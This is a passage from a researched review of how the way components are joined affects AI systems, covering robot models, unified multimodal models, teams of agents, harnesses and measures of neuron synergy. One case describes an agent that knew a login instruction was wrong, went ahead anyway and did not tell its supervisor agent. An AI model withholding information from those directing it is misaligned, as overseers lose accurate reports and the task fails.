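In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence studied how the way components are joined affects robots that follow instructions written in everyday language. The company's π0 model joins a vision-language model, trained on pictures and text from the web, to a smaller action module that produces smooth movements. The action module starts with random internal values. In one example, a robot running π0 was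 told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

The simplest way to protect the vision-language model is to freeze it and train only the action module. This failed, with performance as low as 0%, because a model trained only on web data doesn't represent what a robot needs to move.

Driess and colleagues instead converted movements into tokens and trained the vision-language model to predict them, as it would predict words. The action module learned at the same time from the model's internal activity, but a stop-gradient operation kept its training signals from reaching the model. This operation, written sg, leaves a value unchanged on the forward pass, so sg(x) = x, and treats its derivative as zero on the backward pass. The action module receives the same information as before, but its errors no longer alter the vision-language model.

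In one comparison, the researchers removed only the block and kept the modules, the data and both kinds of movement training. The robot had to put household items in a drawer in a place it had never encountered, and without the block it had trouble following the instructions. On a table-clearing task, a model trained for a single type of robot did well with or without the block, but a model trained on data from many robots completed less of the task without it.

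Mixing ordinary questions about pictures into the training also let robots follow instructions well, even without the block. This fits the explanation that the action module's signals were erasing older knowledge, since practice at the older tasks would restore it. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers judged the loss of knowledge mainly from how the robots behaved.

On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the complete method to reach a similar level. The complete method's advantage in final performance was less certain. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, it scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of 0.09. On each of four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the two scored within 1.2 points of each other. The complete method also uses the movement tokens and the extra picture data, so these comparisons with π0 don't isolate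 the effect of the block.

Timing also mattered. An earlier model, π0-FAST, produced movements one token at a time and needed about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. It followed instructions well but took twice as long to clear the table, and it often failed to open the drawer because its slow movements lacked precision. The new method still trains with tokens but uses the faster action module when the robot is working.

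The direction of information flow also mattered. In a related design called HybridVLA, the part of the model that predicts movement tokens can use the action module's data. Driess and colleagues adapted this design to their own model, and it did much worse on the drawer task than a version that kept the two separate.

### Understanding and drawing pictures in one model

A unified multimodal model can answer questions about pictures and generate new pictures. Its developers hope that each ability will help the other. Knowledge of physics should help the model draw a falling glass, and drawing a route through a maze should help it find the exit.

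*RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models on 1,000 tasks that call for both abilities. In 600 of them, the model has to work something out before it can draw the right picture. In one category of these, the prompt is computer code, and the model must work out the code's output and draw it. In the other 400 tasks, drawing should help the model answer a question, for example about a picture cut into pieces and shuffled.

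Most of the models took two kinds of test. In the direct test, the model had to produce the picture or the answer at once. In the stepwise test, it either wrote out the solution and then drew from that text, or drew an intermediate picture and then answered from that. The trained network was the same in both tests, so any difference came from the order in which it used its abilities and the form of the intermediate result it passed between them.

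BAGEL, an open model, improved from 32.7% to 47.7% on the drawing tasks when it wrote out the solution first. Two-thirds of this gain came from two of the six categories. Scores rose from 7% to 40% on pictures described in code, and from 46% to 74% on pictures that require factual knowledge. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the pictures, but human graders found a similar improvement, from 31.5% to 44.2%.

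BAGEL's large gain is the exception. All 11 models that took both versions of the drawing tasks did better stepwise, but the median gain was only 2.6 points, and two models gained only 0.2. BAGEL evidently had knowledge that it failed to use when drawing directly. The other models may have lacked that knowledge, or have been unable to draw what they had described.

On the tasks where drawing should help with answering, all eight models given both tests did worse stepwise. BAGEL fell from 39.3% to 35.8%, and another model, Ovis-U1, fell from 39.0% to 29.5%. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine the abilities. Poor drawing is at least as likely a cause, because a model that must answer from a bad picture loses information it had at the start. In one of their examples, BAGEL succeeded when given a correct intermediate result.

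Comparisons of separate and unified models also have mixed results. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared unified models with the vision-language models they were built from and found that the unified ones generally did worse on standard questions about images. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), models specialised in understanding likewise did better at comprehension, but closed commercial models that combined both abilities beat specialised image generators at producing images. This may be because the commercial models are larger or better trained.

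According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), answering questions about a picture depends more on what the picture means, while drawing needs fine visual detail. Many developers therefore now give a unified model a separate image encoder for each task.

Training on one ability can also harm another when the two share parameters. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) reports that further training on understanding alone sharply reduced the quality of generated pictures. Both abilities improved when the models were also trained to produce several versions of each picture, including a depth map (a map of how far away everything is). In *UniGP* (2026), training in perception helped generation, reducing the error from 10.73 to 6.89 when the model drew pictures to fit a given depth map. The two tasks overlap, since both depend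 on how depth relates to the shapes in a picture.

### Pipelines and end-to-end models compared

Researchers have also compared modular and end-to-end designs for generating images. An end-to-end design uses a single network for everything from the request to the finished image, while a modular pipeline uses one model to work out what to draw and pass written instructions to another model that draws it.

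Shi and colleagues built a pipeline from two of the strongest separate models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro for understanding and GPT-Image-1 for drawing. It scored 72.7% on the drawing tasks, while the best unified model, Google's closed Nano Banana, scored 63.0%. Without the category of pictures described in code, the pipeline's lead shrinks from 9.7 points to 4.6. Gemini also graded the test.

When the order was reversed, the same two models together did worse overall than Gemini alone. On the tasks where a drawing should help with the answer, Gemini scored 54.8% alone and 31.8% when it had to answer from pictures that GPT-Image-1 had redrawn. On questions about following colour changes through several steps, the score fell from 73% to 27%. Only navigation improved, from 43% to 50%. Both models were among the best available, and text passed information between them much better than pictures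 did.

These comparisons don't settle whether a pipeline is a better design, because the pipeline and the unified models had different components. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) removed most of that difference. Wu, Diao and colleagues trained their models without any ready-made vision component and compared an end-to-end model with a matching pipeline of a planner and an executor. The end-to-end model did better on complex tasks that required both understanding and drawing. They also found that each ability helped the other when the tasks relied on shared knowledge.

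Together, the two studies suggest that stronger components can outweigh a worse way of joining them. An engineer with two excellent separate models may do better with a pipeline, even if an end-to-end model would work better with components of equal quality. The pipeline's lead dates from 2025 and could change as unified models improve.

### From narrow tests to general ability

UniG2U-Bench roughly compares the influence of components and design across more than 30 models. Unified models built from the same vision-language model tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, and this pattern was much weaker among models that shared only a similar architecture. This suggests that the starting component shaped a model's abilities more than the general plan for joining understanding and drawing. But models with the same starting component also share most of their training data, and models with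 similar architectures can still differ in many details of how their parts are connected.

EMO comes closest to testing general ability, because it used a wide range of questions on language, common sense, mathematics and academic subjects. With the whole model running, scores under two ways of routing differed by two points or less. The large effects in other comparisons appeared under less ordinary conditions: after most of the experts had been removed, in a room new to the robot, or with a prompt written in code. An average over familiar tasks may therefore underestimate the effect of how the parts are joined. A direct answer would require varying how they are joined and testing the results across many unfamiliar tasks, which none of these experiments did.

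Synthetic tasks can prove that an effect is possible and help to explain it. Mittal and colleagues could measure how much imperfect routing reduced performance only because they had written the rules themselves. Nobody knows how many rules a task such as running a household contains, or whether it divides into separate rules, so we can't estimate the size of the effect in a general system from its size in their networks.

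It is also unclear whether the benefit holds at larger scales. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their brain-inspired experts helped a one-billion-parameter model more clearly than a three-billion-parameter one, and they did not test anything larger. Larger models might develop a useful organisation with less imposed structure, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

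## Systems built from several agents and tools

In systems of agents built on language models, researchers can change how the components are joined without retraining anything. Several agents can run the same trained model, and a programmer can rearrange them by changing only which messages they exchange. Experiments with such arrangements are also relevant to the suggestion by Tomašev and colleagues that general capability could come from many agents working together.

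### Five arrangements with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work without any contact. A final step puts their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives subtasks to three agents, checks what they send back and can assign more work, for up to five rounds.
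- In a decentralised team, three agents send their findings and objections to one another over three rounds of debate, then settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the agents can also send each other a limited number of messages.

A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one context window. In a team, an agent can use another's findings only if they arrive in a message, and messages leave things out.

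The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and computing budget. These are the average success rates for three of the five arrangements:

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
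| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Across all tasks and teams, the average change from working as a team was almost zero, because large gains in finance offset large losses in Minecraft. The software and command-line results are less certain, since each combination attempted only 20 of those tasks.

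Financial analysis is easy to divide into parts. In a centralised team, one agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and explored none of them in depth.

Crafting in Minecraft does not split in this way. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting to three different agents. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

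Messages also use up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team took 44.3. If each has 4,800 tokens, the single agent can use about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it also causes part of the loss, which a larger budget might reduce.

### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents, so the 17.2 figure is not a ratio of failure rates.

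The larger figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in records of the agents' work. Independent agents exchange no messages, so one agent's mistake cannot mislead another, but their mistakes reach the final output because nothing checks them. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before combining the results, and agents in a debate can challenge one another. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

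More channels can also create new errors. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, affected 12.4% of the hybrid teams' work, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

Mistakes can spread in tightly connected teams of agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact or a misdirected message can affect round after round of work, until it is hard to tell where the failure began.

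### How much the arrangement explains

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the task and measurements of how the agents in each arrangement coordinate. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

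This is weak evidence that coordination is unimportant. For each measurement, such as error amplification, the researchers gave each arrangement a single value and used it for every task. An equation built this way cannot easily represent an arrangement that helps in finance but does harm in Minecraft.

The equation was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back combinations. But for each of three newer models tested on web research, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

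### Capable agents that fail together

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents built with seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Their dataset contains 1,642 records of teams at work. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. System design failures include repeating finished steps and losing the conversation history. Failures between agents include withholding information and not asking for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

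In one case, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor, and the login failed. The team had the information it needed, but the agent giving the instructions did not. A more capable phone agent might have reported the problem, so the way the agents were organized was not the only cause of the failure.

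Cemri and colleagues also redesigned some of the systems while keeping the same language model, which improved results by up to 15.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that performance depends on how the components are integrated, though a redesign can add new instructions and checks as well as new connections.

Finding a failure in a run's record does not prove that it caused the task to fail, because successful runs can contain the same kind of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents approved a faulty result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

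The list of failures also depends on the type of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that keep private information and work for different people have no shared conversation history to lose, but they can fail in other ways, such as by doing something that serves one person and harms another.

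### Teams and their best members

A team could fail to use its most knowledgeable member even when every message arrives. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises that psychologists use on human groups. In one, four agents had to imagine they had crashed on the Moon and rank 15 items by importance for survival. The researchers gave one agent the experts' reasoning about each item. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted.

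The teams' rankings contained 79% more error than the informed agent's own rankings. Telling the other agents who the expert was did not help, as the teams' error was then 82% higher. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams.

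Human groups usually perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. The researchers suspect that language model teams differ because the models are trained to be agreeable, but did not test this. Compromise also has a benefit, since a team with one agent trying to sabotage the ranking did only slightly worse than usual.

These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. With a mixture of stronger models on 100 questions from each of five academic and factual tests, the results were more favourable to teams:

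| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that ordinary teams fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%. The "expert" here, shown in the last column, is whichever model happened to be right on each question. Four of the five teams scored within two points of the best single model, a gap small enough to be chance. A team told whom to trust on each question beat the best single model on four tests, but no real team would have such reliable advice.

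These teams roughly matched their best member and missed most of the benefit of combining their members' different knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one member had the right answer to almost half the questions, but the team answered just over a quarter correctly.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar losses in agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents turned weak evidence into a confident estimate without checking it.

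### Shared aims and different roles

Groups of agents can also fail because their members are too alike. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or the others' guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

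Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 500, and each agent guesses 48, for a total of 480. They learn that the total is too low, so each adds 5, which makes 530. They then learn that it is too high, so each subtracts 5, and the total is 480 again. If four agents had added 5 and the others had kept their guesses, the group would have hit the target. Each agent adjusted sensibly, but the group needed its members to react differently from one another.

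Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had a made-up personality, and in the third, they had both of these and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The third condition produced the clearest division of roles and the most stable groups, but success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

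Riedl then looked at whether the pattern of guesses predicted success. He treated redundant information, which is available from either of two agents, as a sign that they shared a goal, and synergistic information, which requires both agents, as a sign that they had complementary roles. Neither measure predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) take this as evidence that teams must balance integration with differentiation. The result fits the phone example, where the agents had distinct roles but did not keep each other informed, and the Moon exercise, where the agents reached agreement by discarding what made one of them useful. But it comes from one artificial game, and Riedl measured the pattern and the success in the same groups, so the pattern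 may not have caused the success.

### The software around one model

A single agent's results also depend on its harness, the software around the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public leaderboard of an earlier version of the test. When a model appeared with more than one harness, the gap between its best and worst scores was typically 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses and ranged from 34% to 63%. Changing the model within one harness typically made a 12-point difference. Different teams chose which results to submit, and some worked harder than others or tuned their harness to a particular model. Even repeat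 submissions of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points.

A controlled comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects. It tested three recent open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The simplest harness gave the model one general tool for running commands and stopped any command that ran longer than 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for differences between models and 0.3% for differences between harnesses.

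The last figure is small because success on a single task depends mostly on the task's difficulty and on luck. If half of all attempts succeed, a share of 0.3% still means that harnesses typically score about 3 percentage points above or below the average. The models' share of 2.7% means a difference of about 8 points. The harness also had a large effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the simplest harness and 1.3 million in one of the others.

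Averages can hide a poor match between a model and a harness. One of the three models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore proposes counting such mismatches as part of the harness's influence, along with its average effect.

The influence of the harness also varies with the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses agree on which models are best, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one test and 0.15 on a test of website use, although the second figure is very uncertain. A harness can also change which tasks a model solves while leaving its total score about the same.

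Small tests exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness lowered GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks from 67% to 40%. The difference was four tasks out of 15, and chance alone could account for about two of those.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

If stronger models can make up for a poor arrangement of agents, the arrangement should matter less as models improve. Kim and colleagues argue that teams help little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold correctly indicated whether a team would help in 15 of 16 later comparisons. But the part of their equation that tests the idea lost statistical significance once they accounted for the results coming from only six sets of tasks.

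Their web research results for three models from late 2025 give no sign that the arrangement had stopped mattering:

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

For each model, the best and worst arrangements were 13 or 14 points apart, though differences of a few points could be due to chance. The models differed by up to 11 points when working alone, but by only two in their best teams.

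Gains from better models and better arrangements of components can also add up. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces progress on a test of planning trips under many constraints, such as a budget and a fixed number of days. GPT-4 often met single constraints but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. Later reasoning models reached about 10%. Adding programs that check each plan raised this to about 65%.

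Recent successes show that general-purpose models can do a lot with fairly loose connections to other components. "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Even this partial success is notable for a general-purpose model, because the robot models that Driess and colleagues studied needed an action module and carefully arranged training.

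Neither case includes a comparison of different arrangements, so neither shows how much the results depended on the model and how much on the way people connected it to its tools. Rewriting a program also suits agents unusually well, because they can check the new version against the original.

The ten-step task from earlier suggests why checks may remain useful as models improve. With a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, checks raised success from 35% to 60%. With a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, they raise it only from 90% to 95%. But people give better models longer tasks, and over 200 steps, checks raise the second model's success from 13% to 37%.

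## Measuring specialisation and integration inside trained networks

People design the harness around a language model and the messages that agents exchange, but training sets the connections inside the model. Researchers have studied the resulting organisation in two ways. They look for neurons that matter for one kind of task but not others, and they calculate how much information components carry together that none of them carries alone.

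### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Han and colleagues gave 46 tasks to six open language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

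A direct way to find the neurons behind an answer is to replace one neuron's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second, and see whether the answer changes. These models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each, so testing them one at a time would take far too long. The researchers instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effect for all neurons at once:

score = (a₁ − a₂) × g

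Here a₁ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt and a₂ is its activity on the alternative. The gradient g estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would rise if the neuron became slightly more active. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.5, its score is 1. Another neuron may respond just as differently to the two words but have no influence on the verb, so its gradient and score are both zero.

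For each task, the researchers listed the top 0.1% of neurons, or roughly 2,000. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For lists of 2,000, that means about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains.

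Two random lists of that length would share only about two neurons, so tasks in different domains still have a lot in common. The specialisation is strongest among the few neurons that matter most, and the gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap shrinks as the lists grow. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

### Disturbing those neurons

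A high score is only an estimate of a neuron's influence. Han and colleagues checked these estimates by ablation, which means switching off or corrupting part of a network to see what stops working. They ran the model on one task after replacing the activity of the top neurons for a different task with the activity those neurons would have had on the alternative prompt for the task being run.

| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
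|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. About two-thirds of the within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, which had the largest effect, so the average within-domain loss falls to about 19 points if each domain counts equally. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

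This kind of ablation is also unusually harsh, because activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activity, which removes their information without pushing the model towards the wrong answer. The losses within a domain shrank to between 2 and 8 points, evidently because other neurons could perform much of the same function, but they were still larger than the losses across domains.

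The pattern might have come from the tasks themselves, since problems about physics share words for objects and materials. As a control, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks, but on the reasoning tasks it usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Its language neurons separated from the rest, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

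The researchers also sorted the tasks into four groups by the neurons they shared. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Sorting the tasks by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best, so shared vocabulary explains at most part of the pattern. The GPT-2 control does not show that separation makes larger models better at reasoning, because those models also differ from GPT-2 in size and training.

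### Why training might separate tasks

Biologists have often explained specialisation in the brain as a way to save energy. The brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy, and it uses less when only a few neurons are active for each task. The training of these language models does not penalise active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy.

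They suggest that specialisation arises because tasks interfere with one another. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require logic to eliminate suspects, social reasoning to work out motives and physical reasoning to decide whether a shot through the window was possible. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals could mix. Learning could also suffer, because an adjustment that improves arithmetic might damage what the same neurons had learned about motives. The robot models of Driess and colleagues seem to have had this second problem when signals from a new action module disrupted older knowledge.

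The explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested by comparing models whose training tasks interfere to different degrees. Also, unlike the situation in the detective novel, each of the 46 tasks draws mainly on one domain. Results on these tasks can therefore show that a model keeps its kinds of reasoning apart, but not how well it combines them.

### Modules that single neurons do not reveal

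A network can have modules even if none of its neurons is specialised. For example, it might store one quantity as the sum of two neurons' activity and another as the difference. Switching off either neuron damages both quantities, so neither neuron appears specialised. But removing the sum while leaving the difference intact damages only the first quantity.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such patterns in small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers looked for a double dissociation between these two tasks, in which damage to one part of the network impairs only the first task and damage to another part impairs only the second.

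In one type of network, removing groups of single neurons produced no double dissociation, with a score of 0.00. Searching for patterns of activity across neurons raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible search raised it to 0.47. In another type of network, with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activity), groups of single neurons already scored 0.59. Whether modules correspond to groups of single neurons can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to the tasks.

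The same approach separated grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the content of a picture from its artistic style in vision models. A flexible enough search might find a separation by luck, so Saha and colleagues tested the patterns on examples they had not used in the search. But for these larger models, they only checked whether they could use each pattern to find similar sentences or pictures. They did not remove the patterns to see what failed, so although the models clearly contain separable information, they may not use it separately.

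### Splitting information into parts

Specialisation is only half of the question. To study integration, researchers use partial information decomposition, the method behind Riedl's measurements of agent groups. It starts from two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, and divides what the sources reveal about the target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left side is the total information that the two sources together give about the target. R is the redundant part, and S is the synergistic part, which requires both sources. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only one source provides. Each source alone gives its unique part plus the redundant part:

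I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

In the first example, Y is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether X₁ is 0 or 1, so X₁ alone gives no information about Y. The same is true of X₂, so R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero. The two coins together determine Y, which is one bit of information, so S is 1. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, each useless without the other.

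In the second example, X₁ and X₂ are both exact copies of Y. Each alone gives one bit about Y, and both together still give only one bit. Since R + U₁ already equals the total of one bit, U₂ and S must be zero. By the same reasoning U₁ is zero, so the whole bit is redundant.

### Redundancy and synergy in the human brain

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) point out in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* that the eyes provide all three kinds of information. Each eye provides unique information about an edge of the visual field that the other cannot see. Colour is largely redundant, because a person with one eye closed still sees it. The depth information that comes from comparing the two views is synergistic.

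The researchers applied the method to brain scans of 100 people at rest. They divided each brain into 232 regions, which gave almost 27,000 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much information the two regions' present activity carried about their activity a moment later, and how much of that information was redundant or synergistic.

Redundancy was most prominent in regions for seeing, hearing and movement, and synergy in the default mode network and a frontoparietal network involved in control. A comparison with thousands of published studies linked the synergistic regions to memory, social cognition and cognitive control. Luppi and colleagues suggest that these regions could act as the workspace in global workspace theory.

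Redundancy was stronger between regions with a direct anatomical connection and between regions in the same brain network, while synergy was stronger between regions without a direct connection and between regions in different networks. This fits the idea that regions in a specialised network share much of the same information, and that complex thought combines information from several networks.

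Synergy also made up a larger share of the information flow in human brains than in macaque brains, while the share of redundancy was the same. Redundancy was more prevalent than synergy in the macaque prefrontal cortex, whereas the human prefrontal cortex is among the most synergistic areas. These comparisons associate synergy with advanced cognition, but the people in the scanner were not doing any task, and the researchers did not disturb any region to test the effect.

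### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They had models from four families write 100-token answers to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to comforting someone after a loss. For every token, they recorded how strongly each attention head was active, and they treated each pair of heads like a pair of brain regions. In one model, a mixture of experts, they used the experts instead of the heads.

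They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, the middle layers were the most synergistic in all four families, and the early and late layers were the most redundant. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) also found redundancy among groups of three heads in early layers, using a different method. A ranking always puts some heads at the top, so the result shows only that the balance is more favourable to synergy in the middle layers than elsewhere. Redundancy may still outweigh synergy in the middle layers.

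The pattern comes from training. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-1B saved at many stages of its training and found that the pattern was absent from the earliest copies and formed gradually. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, found a related change in networks trained on cognitive tasks. Synergy increased as a network learned several different tasks, and tasks that required combining sources of information depended heavily on synergistic neurons.

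Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the synergistic heads affect a model's behaviour. In the first, they switched heads off one after another. The model's predictions changed more when they began with the most synergistic heads than when they chose heads at random. In the second, they added noise to a quarter of the heads and gave the model mathematics problems. The noise did the most damage in the most synergistic heads and the least in the most redundant ones.

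However, the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones mostly near the two ends, so the middle layers may matter for some reason other than synergy. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layer would be a better test. Other researchers have removed middle layers from language models with little loss of performance. The authors suggest that those tests required little integration, but they have not checked this directly.

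They then tried to improve a model by training only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training the most synergistic half worked better than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the most redundant half (by about 5), with five runs of each. With supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

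The authors propose that reinforcement learning encourages a model to generalise, which requires integration, while supervised training encourages it to memorise, which any part of the network can do. But the two kinds of training used different sets of problems, which could account for some of the contrast. The experiment also covered only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and one subject. A gap measured in standard deviations can be large even when the gain in accuracy is small, if repeated runs give very similar results.

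### Limits of the measurements

An attention head outputs a long list of numbers, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced to its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). Outputs of (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, although they pass on different things. The analysis therefore tracks how strongly heads act, and may miss changes in what they pass on. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they did not analyse the neurons that transform each token between the attention steps.

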